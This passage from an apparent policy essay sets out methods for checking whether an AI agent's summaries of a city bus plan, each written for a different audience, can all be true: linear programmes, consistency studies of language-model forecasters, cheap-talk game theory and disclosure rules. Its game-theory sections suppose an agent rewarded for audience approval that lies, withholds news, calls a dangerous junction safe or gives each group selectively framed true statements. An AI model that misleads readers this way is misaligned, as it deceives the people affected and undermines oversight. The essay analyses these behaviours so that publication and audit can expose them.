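For a longer list of claims, the official can use a *linear programme*, a standard calculation that looks for numbers satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities. Finger's version starts with n events that may or may not happen, which gives up to 2ⁿ joint outcomes. Each outcome j has an unknown probability πⱼ. These probabilities can't be negative, and they must add up to 1. Every claim adds one more line. If a notice gives an event the probability p, then

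the sum of πⱼ over all outcomes in which the event happens = p.

For "at least", the equals sign becomes ≥, and for "at most" it becomes ≤. Any set of probabilities that satisfies every line is a forecast that makes all the claims true.

Suppose the city has sent out these three notices:

- Riders: "There is a 70% chance that ridership will grow."
- Drivers: "If ridership grows, all 600 posts will stay."
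- Finance committee: "There is a 50% chance of saving 4 million a year."

The official knows that the city saves the money only by cutting the posts, which leaves four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ridership grows and the posts stay | a |
| Ridership grows, but the posts go and the city saves 4 million | b |
| Ridership does not grow, but the posts stay | c |
| Ridership does not grow, the posts go and the city saves 4 million | d |

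The lines are then:

- a + b + c + d = 1
- a + b = 0.7 (riders)
- b = 0 (drivers)
- b + d = 0.5 (committee)

The riders' and drivers' notices together make a equal to 0.7, and the drivers' and committee's notices make d equal to 0.5. These probabilities add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so no forecast fits all three notices. Any two of them are compatible, though. Without the drivers' notice, for example, b could be 0.2, meaning that the city might cut posts even if ridership grew.

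The same method can show how serious a conflict is. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) find the forecast closest to the stated probabilities and measure the conflict by the largest remaining difference. For the three notices, that difference is about 7 percentage points. The closest forecast gives a 63% chance of growth, a 43% chance of the saving, and a 7% chance of the combination that the drivers' notice rules out. The difference also equals the guaranteed profit per dollar staked from betting against the notices.

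Other kinds of claim can also be written as equations. If the drivers' notice gave a 90% chance that the posts would stay if ridership grew, the equation would be a = 0.9 × (a + b). An expected saving of 2.4 million would be written as 4 × (b + d) = 2.4. Waiting times need only ordinary arithmetic. If four riders in five wait 6 minutes and the rest wait 12, the average is 7.2 minutes, so a notice that gives an average of 8 minutes must be wrong.

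It can be hard to tell by eye whether claims are compatible. In one of Finger's examples, three observers report on an ant colony:

- At least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves.
- At most a third have mandibles or can't carry leaves.
- At most 15% have mandibles.

These reports are compatible, though they may look contradictory. They are all true if 70% of the ants can carry leaves but have no mandibles, 20% have no mandibles and can't carry leaves, 5% have mandibles but can't carry leaves, and 5% have mandibles and can carry leaves.

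The computation needed grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events give up to 1,024 outcomes, and thirty can give more than a billion. Checking whether the claims are compatible is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, programs use *column generation*, which starts with a few outcomes and adds another only when it would bring the forecast closer to the claims. If the forecast still doesn't match the claims and no other outcome would bring it closer, the claims are incompatible.

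Finding a forecast that makes every claim true can take a long search, but the forecast itself can be short. If k claims with exact probabilities are compatible, some forecast with at most k + 1 possible outcomes makes them all true. A city accused of contradicting itself in twenty such claims could reply with a list of at most 21 possible futures and their probabilities, and the official could check the claims against it by addition. The bus plan has so few uncertain events that a spreadsheet would be enough.

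### When comparing pairs is enough

For some sets of summaries, comparing every pair does guarantee a common forecast. N. N. Vorob'ev worked out the condition for probability distributions in 1962, and Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis found one for database tables in 1983, apparently without knowing his work. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, show that the conditions are equivalent and prove a more general theorem that covers both. What matters is how the summaries' topics overlap, which an algorithm published by Graham in 1979 can test:

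1. Cross out any topic that appears in only one summary.
2. Cross out any summary whose remaining topics all appear in another summary.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the algorithm removes everything, the arrangement is *acyclic* and checking pairs is enough. With the three depots, the algorithm removes nothing, because every depot appears in two notices and no notice covers all of another's depots. If the residents' notice were about South and a fourth depot, West, the depots would form a chain from North to West and the algorithm would remove everything. The test runs in polynomial time, according to *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025), so it stays practical for long lists of summaries.

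However, the guarantee applies only if each summary gives the probability of every combination of its topics, and any two summaries give the same probabilities for the topics they share. The three notices about growth, posts and savings pass Graham's test but don't meet this condition, because the drivers' notice doesn't give the chance of growth. If it did, it would have to give 70% to agree with the riders' notice. It would then imply at least a 70% chance that the posts stay, and comparing that with the committee's 50% chance of savings would reveal the conflict.

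Adding detail to the depot notices doesn't make them consistent. If each notice included equal odds for which of its two depots will close, every depot would have a 50% chance of closing in both notices that mention it. The notices would then agree wherever they overlap, but still no single forecast would fit all three.

For a large plan, the official could look for parts that she can check separately. *Directed Cycles in Belief Networks* (2013) uses the 1983 theorem to check probability constraints piece by piece. Counts of people can be harder to check than probabilities because the answer has to be in whole drivers. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that checking whether counts are consistent is NP-complete whenever the topics form a cycle. Three tables that count drivers by depot and shift, by shift and length of service, and by depot and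 length of service would form such a cycle.

### Leaving the search to a language model

Before the official can use a linear programme, somebody has to turn the notices into probabilities. *SelfReflect* (2025) contains a prompt for splitting a summary into mutually exclusive statements with probabilities that add up to 1. Under this prompt, the model gives implied probabilities as well as stated ones, which is risky here. If the city says only that posts "may" go, the model might supply 30%, and the official would then be accusing the city of contradicting a number it never gave. It would be safer to enter "may" as any probability above zero.

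*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims can all be true. If the model answers no, a program searches for a conflicting group that becomes consistent when any single claim is removed. The program splits the claims into halves and checks each one. Both halves may be consistent even though the whole set isn't, in which case the program narrows down one half while including the other half in each check. On claims taken from fact-checking datasets and retrieved documents, this method preserved substantially more valid claims than asking the model to judge the whole set at once.

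A small conflicting group is useful because it gives the official three sentences to ask about instead of twenty. The method's last step, deleting as few claims as possible, would not suit the city, because deleting the residents' sentence would make the depot notices compatible even though that sentence might be the only true one. Someone has to check the plan to find out which depots will close.

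Language models may also miss this kind of conflict. He and colleagues describe a longer version of the depot puzzle with a loop of claims. Each claim is either that one item is the same as the next or that the two differ. Changing any one claim changes whether the loop is consistent, so a judge has to keep track of all of them. He and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that such problems are difficult for models of this type.

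Asking a model about every pair of claims is not a good substitute for checking the whole set, because it misses some conflicts and can also raise false alarms. Twenty claims make 190 pairs. If all the pairs are compatible and the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 98%. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) instead trains a model to score a whole set of statements at once.

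### Forecasts from separate conversations

Without a fixed record, an agent that writes each notice in a new session has to re-estimate the probabilities each time. Several studies have tested whether language models' estimates agree under these conditions.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models by asking them logically related questions separately and applying ten rules to the answers. One rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. The paper counted a violation if it was at least as serious as giving two opposite outcomes 50% and 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites 58% of the time and the rule about wording 56%. The agent might also answer opposite questions separately,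 such as "Will all the posts stay?" for the drivers and "Will the city cut any posts?" for the committee.

That model is now old. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models to forecast next-day stock returns. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they asked fourteen related questions, each in a separate session. They measured how far the answers were from the nearest coherent forecast, and the average distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. In one particularly bad set of answers, a model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined, instead of 78.33%.

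Naming the company also made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and adding a news headline made them worse still. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. The intended reader of a notice is also irrelevant to whether ridership will grow, though Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether mentioning an audience makes forecasts less coherent. The simplest protection for a city is to settle on the forecast before drafting the notices.

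An agent can also become more consistent without becoming a better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answers to satisfy a chosen rule. The adjusted answers followed that rule more closely, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. They point out that a forecaster could satisfy several rules by answering 50% to everything. That forecaster would break a rule about conditional probabilities, because a 50% chance of growth and a 50% chance of cuts given growth imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

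### The same questions for every reader

Checking the claims by calculation can't show what people conclude from them. A linear programme would find the four favourable sentences about the bus plan consistent, but the drivers could still expect to keep their jobs while the committee expects the 4 million.

To find out, the city or the union can put the same questions to readers of every notice:

1. What is the chance that all 600 driver posts will stay?
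2. What is the chance that the city will save 4 million a year?
3. How long will riders on the outer routes wait for a bus?
4. How many serious pedestrian injuries a year do you expect on the new corridors?

Readers should be able to answer that they can't tell from the notice, and then still give their best guess. If the drivers' average answer to the first question is 80% and the committee's average answer to the second is 70%, the total is 150%, so at least one group is wrong about its chances, even if every sentence it read was true.

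The readers may cause some of the difference. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study in which people chose between summaries written in response to their own questions, predicts that readers with different backgrounds will disagree about the same summary. They have good reason to disagree about which summary is most useful, but less reason to disagree about how many minutes an outer rider will wait. To separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text, some drivers should read the committee's summary and some finance staff should read the drivers' notice. If the answers change with the text, the wording is causing the difference. If drivers are hopeful whichever one they read, rewriting their notice may not help much.

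People also give inconsistent probabilities on their own. One driver might put the chance of keeping every post at 80% and the chance of the saving at 50% without noticing the conflict. If a record exists, another group should read it in full and answer the same questions, to show how much inconsistency remains without the notices. The groups can't be very small. With twenty readers in each and a typical spread of 25 percentage points in their answers, a difference of less than about 15 points between two averages could be chance.

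Nobody appears to have tried this on summaries of a plan. The nearest precedent found is *ReLay* (2026), which compares two ways of explaining medical research to the public. Some participants read an expert's standard summary. Others put at least three questions to a chatbot, then read a summary that a language model had personalised using that conversation. Both groups answered the same kind of comprehension questions, so the researchers could compare their understanding. However, the questions all had answers in the expert's summary. For the bus plan, questions drawn only from the drivers' notice would not cover any consequence it omits, so they should come from all the notices together, or from the record if there is one.

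A language model can do a rough version first. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) gives a model a summary and a fixed list of questions, and asks whether a reader could answer each one and which sentences contain the answer. Running the same list on all four notices would produce a table of which questions each notice's readers could answer. If three notices don't answer the question about injuries, the official can see that without having the record. The table would not show what a hopeful driver infers from the word "if" in a notice.

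### Claims that fit any forecast

A notice can't conflict with anything on a subject it doesn't mention, so the compatibility test gives the city an incentive to say less. The check for required items addresses this problem when there is a record, and the shared questions partly address it when there isn't. Neither comparison will reveal an error that appears in every notice because they all used the same forecast.

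Vague wording is harder to deal with because the notice appears to cover the subject. "Some posts may go" is true for any chance above zero, and so is "savings are possible". Even a defined scale leaves room for argument. changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* uses the IPCC's scale and describes its categories as having "fuzzy boundaries". If "likely" can include 50%, the drivers' posts and the committee's savings can both be called likely.

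Ranges have the same weakness, though it is easier to measure. Suppose the drivers read that the chance of keeping every post is between 50% and 70%, and the committee reads the same range for the chance of the saving. Both notices are true if each chance is exactly 50%, but readers who take the middle of the range will expect 60% each, or 120% in total. If a city allows ranges w percentage points wide, the midpoints of two such ranges can add up to as much as 100% plus w without the test finding a conflict.

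The city could prevent most of this if its wording rules required every notice to state, at a minimum, the size of the change, the date, the people affected and one number for each probability, including the chance that any "if" will be met.

The 40% chance of growth comes from only ten cities, which may be too few to support an exact number, and a range might seem more honest. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend numbers where possible and verbal assessments where appropriate. For the bus plan, the city can give 40% as its best estimate and add that the evidence is weak. Even if the estimate is inaccurate, the official can use it to compare the notices, because the city has committed to using the same number in all of them. If the union has its own estimate of 20%, the official should test the claims based on each estimate separately, since two forecasters can disagree without either contradicting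 themselves.

No one seems to have published a test of such a rule for sets of summaries. In a simple experiment, researchers would write two sets of notices for each of several plans, one under the rule and one without it, and plant the same conflicts in both. They could then count how many conflicts the linear programme found in each set, and ask readers whether the extra numbers made the notices harder to understand.

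## Deciding who may read which summary

The union official could compare the four notices because she had copies of them all. The city could instead send each notice only to its intended readers. That choice affects who can find a contradiction afterwards. It can also change what the author writes, because a sentence that reassures the drivers may harm the author if the finance committee also reads it.

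### One author and two audiences

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be verified. A notice based on a secret record comes close to this. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when two audiences should believe such statements. Their model has four parts:

1. The world is in one of two states, and only the sender knows which.
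2. The sender makes a claim about the state, either privately to one audience or publicly to both.
3. Each audience chooses between two actions. One suits it best in the first state and the other in the second, whatever the other audience does.
4. The sender's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one for each audience's choice.

In the bus plan, suppose the new network has run for a year and only the agent has seen the final passenger count. Depending on the count, there will be both job cuts and a saving, or neither. The committee must decide whether to budget for the saving, and the drivers whether to look for other work.

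Suppose also that the city scores the agent on how well each group receives the plan. The agent then scores higher if the committee expects a saving and the drivers feel safe. The table shows how many points the agent gains or loses when a group believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| | Posts go, city saves | Posts stay, no saving |
|---|---|---|
| Committee believes the truth | +3 | −1 |
| Drivers believe the truth | −1 | +3 |
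| Both believe the truth | +2 | +2 |

When the agent messages the committee privately, it gains 3 points by reporting a saving if there is one. If there is none, telling the truth would lose it a point, so it reports a saving anyway. Committee members who understand these incentives learn nothing from the message, because they would have read the same thing either way. For the same reason, the drivers learn nothing from a private message that their posts are safe.

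In public, the agent has to make the same claim to both groups, who know that the saving is the drivers' pay. The agent earns 3 − 1 = 2 points for telling the truth in either state and nothing for lying, so it tells the truth and both groups can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. One of their examples is a firm that would like the rating agency to think it rich, so that its credit rating is high, and the union to think it poor, so that wage demands are low, but can't achieve both with one public announcement.

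In general, let v₁ and v₂ be what the sender gains in each state when the first audience believes the truth, and w₁ and w₂ the same for the second audience. The sender can be honest:

- in private with the first audience if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0
- in private with the second audience if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0
- in public if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

A sender who can be honest with each audience in private can therefore be honest in public too, but the reverse isn't true. The size of each payoff matters as well as its sign. If the drivers' reaction to job cuts lowered the agent's payoff by 4 points instead of 1, the agent would earn 3 − 4 = −1 by telling the truth when jobs were being cut, so it would publicly deny the cuts.

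### When a second audience makes things worse

Publicity can also end honest communication that worked in private. Suppose the agent has studied a junction on one of the new corridors. The city's road engineers will fix the junction if it is dangerous, and the agent gains from telling them the truth. Residents who hear that it is dangerous will oppose the whole plan.

| | Junction is dangerous | Junction is safe |
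|---|---|---|
| Engineers believe the truth | +2 | +2 |
| Residents believe the truth | −3 | +1 |
| Both believe the truth | −1 | +3 |

The agent would tell the engineers the truth in private, but in public it would call the junction safe whether or not it was, so neither the engineers nor the residents would learn anything from its report. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*. They suggest that people write less honest letters of recommendation when the subject will read them, and that public treaty negotiations can turn into posturing.

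If bad news lost the agent only 1 point with the residents, the first total would be +1. The agent would then be honest in public, and the residents would get the truth because the engineers were also listening. Publishing can therefore inform the residents or stop the agent from reporting bad news, depending on how many points the agent loses from their anger.

### When the author prefers to say nothing

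Even when the agent can be honest in public, it may prefer to stay silent. Before anyone sees the passenger count, the forecast gives a 60% chance of cuts. Suppose that is enough for the committee to plan on the money, while a 40% chance that the posts are safe is enough for most drivers to stay. If the agent stays silent, it gets 3 points either way, all from the committee if the posts are cut and all from the drivers if they are kept, compared with 2 if it tells everyone the truth.

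In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay with the firm as long as she thinks she has a reasonable chance, so the boss has a reason not to say who will be promoted. A city that lets the agent decide whether to make an announcement could likewise end up with none, so it should fix the date and contents in advance.

### Claims that readers can verify

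The comparison between private and public communication changes if the agent can prove its claims. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) shows that when the sender can make certifiable statements, mutual discipline disappears and a new problem, *mutual subversion*, becomes possible, in which the sender reveals everything to each audience in private but not in public.

The bus example shows why. Suppose the agent can show or withhold the passenger count but can't forge it. With the original payoffs, the agent would show the committee the count if it meant a saving. The committee could infer from silence that there was no saving, so it would learn the truth in private either way. The drivers would too, so neither group would need the other present.

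Now suppose the agent gains only 1 point for a welcome truth and loses 3 for an unwelcome one. The private messages still work, but the agent loses 2 points by showing the count in public, whether posts are staying or going. If readers take silence to mean that posts are going, the agent does better to stay silent when they are staying, and vice versa. No interpretation of silence makes the agent reveal the count in both cases.

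This argument for private messages depends on readers treating silence as bad news. The receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game were not suspicious enough of silence, so I wouldn't rely on drivers to draw the right conclusion from a missing number.

### Mixing public and private messages

With only two possible states, the sender can reveal either everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) lets the state be any number from 0 to 1. Two audiences each pick a number. The sender wants both to pick the true number, but each audience prefers the true number plus its own *bias*. In the paper's main examples, a sender who speaks in public communicates as if to one audience whose bias is the average of the two.

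| Biases of the two audiences | What private messages convey | What a public message conveys | Better for the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and ½ | Everything to the first, nothing to the second | Nothing | Private |
| −½ and ½ | Nothing | Everything | Public |
| 0 and just over ¼ | Everything to the first, nothing to the second | Something to both | Public |
| 0 and just under ½ | Everything to the first, nothing to the second | Very little to both | Private |

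Public messages work best when the audiences' biases are opposed and roughly cancel out, as the drivers' and the committee's do over the sixty posts. Private messages are at least as good as public ones when the average bias is large. Goltsman and Pavlov also show that a sender can often convey more by using both than by using either alone. For the bus plan, the city could publish the forecast and then answer individual drivers' questions privately.

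### What happened in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. In each round, one student saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", which could be false. Each receiver then chose one of two actions. The students played 18 rounds with one receiver and 20 with two, changing partners and roles at random. Everyone could see the payoffs, so the receivers could work out whether the sender had a reason to lie.

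The theory predicts that all messages will be true where honesty is possible, and that half will be true elsewhere, the same as chance. In the table, an audience "believed" a message if it chose the action that would be best if the message were true.

| Case | True messages to first audience alone | True messages to second audience alone | True messages in public | First audience believed the public message | Second audience believed the public message |
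|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both in private | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One audience disciplines the sender | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Honest with neither | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

The senders behaved much as the theory predicts. In mutual discipline, the case most like the bus plan, the share of true messages rose from 43% and 63% in private to 94% in public. The receivers believed most of the public messages, but they were too trusting in private, where they believed 81% and 85% of messages.

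Receivers did worse when only one of them had a conflict with the sender. In the second row of the table, 92% of public messages were true, but the second audience believed only 17% of them. Those students must have chosen the wrong action at least about three times in four. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the students considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other audience, whose presence was keeping the sender honest. Under subversion, the first audience believed only 22% of messages although 80% were true, and would have done better by ignoring the messages.

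These mistakes became less common with practice, but drivers may vote on only one bus plan. If the city wants drivers to believe a public notice, it should say in the notice that the committee is reading the same figures.

The players' choices also affected only themselves and the sender, whereas in a city, a strike by the drivers could wipe out the committee's saving. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters studied a game in which an established firm had a reason to understate demand to two possible competitors. The competitors learned true information from the firm's messages, but they entered the market no more efficiently than they could have without any messages.

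### Persuading people with the same facts

So far, the sender has known something the audience did not. An author can also mislead people who already have all the facts, by telling them how to interpret those facts. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2019), an investor looks at an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. She begins with no idea of the entrepreneur's success rate and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is then

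(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Assuming the same success rate throughout, this gives 4/7, or 57%. The entrepreneur could instead say that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count, which gives 4/5, or 80%.

In the example, the 57% is correct, but the entrepreneur's story seems to explain the past better. The exact sequence of two failures and three successes had a 1.7% chance under a single rate and an 8.3% chance if the rate changed after the second failure. An investor who chooses the story that makes the known facts most likely will choose the wrong one.

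An agent could do the same with the ten cities behind the ridership forecast. Suppose ridership rose after each of the three most recent redesigns. The agent tells the drivers that travel habits have changed and only those three cities are relevant, so the chance of growth is 80% and their posts look safe. It tells the committee that only the five cities that kept their fares are relevant. Ridership rose in one of those five, so the chance of growth is 2/7, or 29%, and the chance of a saving is 71%.

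The two groups' hopes now add up to 151%, though every city result they read was true. The drivers' story fits the ten results about ten times as well as a single rate does, and the committee's fits about 1.3 times as well. If the notices gave only the selected cities and left readers to work out the percentages, a test of the claims would find no contradiction.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume rather passive readers, who don't invent their own interpretations, don't distrust a story because its author is biased, and don't allow for the author having chosen it after seeing the data. A union with a statistician would do at least some of these things.

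### Why private stories can persuade more people

A public story has to persuade everyone at once. Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine a broker who wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund that has had high returns. Pat starts out thinking there is a 20% chance the fund is good, and Oscar thinks there is a 40% chance. Each will buy if his estimate rises above 50%. High returns had a 35% chance under Pat's existing view of how returns relate to quality and a 64% chance under Oscar's. Neither will accept a new story under which high returns were less likely than under his existing view.

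The broker could say that good funds always have high returns and that bad ones sometimes have them by luck. The result depends on how often bad funds get lucky:

| Bad funds have high returns | Pat | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| 19% of the time | High returns had a 35% chance, so he accepts the story. His belief rises to 57%, and he buys. | High returns had only a 51% chance, so he rejects the story. |
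| 40% of the time | High returns had a 52% chance, so he accepts the story. His belief rises to only 38%, and he doesn't buy. | High returns had a 64% chance, so he accepts the story. His belief rises to 63%, and he buys. |

The broker can persuade both men only by telling each a different story in private. A single story would work on both if they started with the same belief or interpreted returns in the same way. Publishing the summaries therefore limits an author most when the groups differ in both their starting beliefs and how they interpret evidence, as drivers and a finance committee probably do. The result is theoretical, and real readers may be less sensitive to such differences.

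Publishing every account helps less if the writer already shows all of them to everyone. In Aina's *Tailored Stories* (2024), a politician gives voters two accounts of an election before the result. One is that the count is almost always correct. The other is that officials will nearly always report his defeat if he wins, and will otherwise report a result at random. Each voter adopts whichever account makes the announced result more likely, given who she expected to win.

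A voter who gave a candidate a 70% chance of winning will believe the count if he wins and the conspiracy theory if he loses. Either way, she ends up more than 80% sure that he is the rightful winner. A voter who gave him a 30% chance will believe the conspiracy theory if he wins and the count if he loses, and ends up almost certain that he isn't the rightful winner. The starting belief that separates the two groups is about 33%. Aina offers polls from the 2020 US presidential election as suggestive evidence, but her result is also theoretical.

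For the bus plan, this is a reason not to publish many competing interpretations and leave readers to choose. The agent's and the union's estimates can still appear side by side, because they aren't contradictory in Aina's sense. A good first month for ridership would be a reason to raise both estimates.

### An agent as the author

These models assume that people have known aims and that a sender knows who will read each message, which may not be true of an AI agent. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the committee could work out what to believe because it knew the sender's payoffs, but perhaps nobody knows exactly what an agent's training has led it to favour. The city does control how it scores the agent, though. If it stopped giving points for each group's approval, it might remove the incentive that publicity is meant to offset.

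Publicity also won't change what an author writes unless the author takes the other readers into account. If the prompt mentions only drivers, the agent has no reason to write for anyone else, even if the city later puts the notice online. The prompt should therefore name the notice's other readers. Battaglini and Makarov's senders were students, so their results don't show how a language model would respond to this information. To test this, the city could have the agent draft the notices with and without a line in the prompt saying that every group will read them, then compare what each version leaves out.

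A bigger problem is that the agent can mislead people without lying. In the two-state model, a sender either names one state or says nothing useful, but the agent can also give the drivers and the committee different "if" sentences, each favourable to its reader. Both could be posted on the same noticeboard without exposing a lie. Taraz and colleagues' agents often used true facts this way to keep a secret. Publication therefore works best together with the rule on required items, which requires the agent to state the chance of cuts in the drivers' notice.

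An agent can also tailor private summaries to each reader more easily than a broker can. It could write 600 versions of the drivers' notice, and if drivers have been asking it questions, it may be able to infer roughly what each of them already believes.

### Three ways to let people compare

| Arrangement | Who can find a conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every summary and the record | Anyone with time to compare them | The city may have to withhold some facts, and frank advice may become vague |
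| Attach a note of what the other groups read | Every reader of the notice | The note makes the notice longer and can itself be slanted |
| Let an auditor read everything | The auditor | Readers have to trust the auditor |

Publishing every summary is the simplest option, and it suits the bus plan because the groups' interests conflict. With all the summaries public, the union, a journalist or a suspicious resident can compare them.

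A note would also reach drivers who read only their own notice. Their note could read, "The finance committee's summary gives a 60% chance of saving 4 million a year by cutting 60 driver posts." Someone should copy the claim word for word from the committee's summary, because a paraphrase gives the agent another chance to soften it. The note should cover only claims that bear on the reader's decision, or each notice would grow to include the other three.

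An auditor can read material that the city can't publish, but can't judge what a driver will infer from a notice. Readers also learn only the auditor's conclusion. The union is more likely to accept that conclusion if it helped choose the auditor.

I would publish the record and all four notices, put a one-sentence note in each, and use the auditor for whatever has to stay secret. The engineers could still get frank advice about the junction in private, provided the agent enters in the record any danger it finds. That rule restores some of the agent's incentive to call the junction safe, so the engineers should also have the accident data and do their own check.

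### The US rule against telling some investors first

US financial regulators faced a similar choice when companies gave favoured analysts and large investors early news of their results. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). It requires a company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, to publish that information at the same time.

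If the company discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly after a senior official learns of the mistake, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. The company may still speak privately to people who owe it a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret.

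Unlike the EU's prospectus rule, which covers whether statements agree, Regulation FD covers who hears important news and when. A city with a similar rule could not tell the committee about the sixty posts on Monday and wait until Friday to tell the drivers. It could still give the committee more detail about the budget, as long as that detail included nothing important that the drivers hadn't been told.

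Regulation FD doesn't by itself require a company to publish news it has told nobody. An agent could follow the same rule by telling none of the groups, so the city would still need its fixed date for an announcement.

### Profits for shareholders and profits for tax

Companies also describe one year's business to two audiences, and they usually want shareholders to see high profits and the tax authority to see low ones. Farrell and Gibbons discuss an accounting choice that affects what both see. Suppose a shop buys one lamp for 10 dollars and a second for 15, then sells one for 20. Its profit, which is also the amount it pays tax on, is 10 dollars if it counts the older lamp as sold and 5 dollars if it counts the newer one.

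Many US firms kept calculating their costs from older stock during the inflation of the 1970s, although this could raise their taxes. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that they wanted to show investors the higher profit. US law requires firms that use the newer-stock method for tax to use it in shareholder reports too, so they must give both audiences the same figure. As Farrell and Gibbons point out, this isn't cheap talk, because the reported figure determines the tax.

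In many other cases, the two profits may differ. For example, a firm can write off equipment faster for tax than in its accounts. Since the 2004 tax year, US corporations with assets of at least 10 million dollars have had to file Schedule M-3 with their tax return. The full version starts with the profit in the financial statements and lists, line by line, the differences that lead to taxable income. It separates temporary differences, which reverse in later years, from permanent ones.

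An auditor of the bus notices could ask for a similar sheet. Suppose redundancy payments would cost the city 1 million in the second year:

| Item | Drivers' notice | Committee's summary | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 60 posts go | 60% | 60% | No difference |
| Saving in year two | 4 million in pay | 3 million after redundancy payments | The committee needs the net figure for its budget |
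| Serious injuries on the corridors | From 2 a year to 3 | Not mentioned | None given |

The auditor could accept the second row if both texts state what their figure includes, but would send the third row back to the department. The summaries on the sheet can differ, but somebody has to give a reason for each difference.

Tax returns are confidential, so shareholders can't read Schedule M-3. They rely on the tax authority to examine the differences, but it does this to collect tax, not to protect shareholders. The bus auditor should therefore have a written duty to the readers of the notices.

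### What the city may keep secret

Some information should stay private. The public notice can say that the 60 most recently hired drivers may lose their posts, and a letter can tell each of them that they are affected. Nobody else needs the names. The letters add personal detail to the public forecast but don't change it.

A secret reason for the plan, such as the possible sale of a depot, is harder to handle. The department could tell the auditor about the negotiations and write in the riders' notice, "We have a further reason that we cannot disclose before 1 March. The auditor has confirmed that it does not change the figures in this notice." Riders may not like that statement, and some will guess the reason, but they will know that the explanation is incomplete. The date prevents the department from keeping the secret indefinitely.

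The auditor's report can also be withheld. *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar, 2026) studies this problem in bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a crisis. A regulator might announce a rule for disclosing the results, then withhold an unfavourable one. Certifying each published result doesn't solve the problem, because the public would still see only the favourable ones.

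Azar's solution is a cryptographic protocol that sends depositors the result with proof that the announced rule was followed. The bank's accounts stay hidden, and the regulator doesn't learn the result before it goes out. Somebody still has to confirm that the accounts are accurate, so a similar system for the bus plan could keep a forecast secret but wouldn't fix errors in it.

The city can take the same precaution without cryptography. The auditor should send the verdict to the department, the union, the committee and the residents at the same time, on a date the city announces before the audit begins. If the auditor reported to the department first, the department could delay an embarrassing verdict until after the drivers vote.
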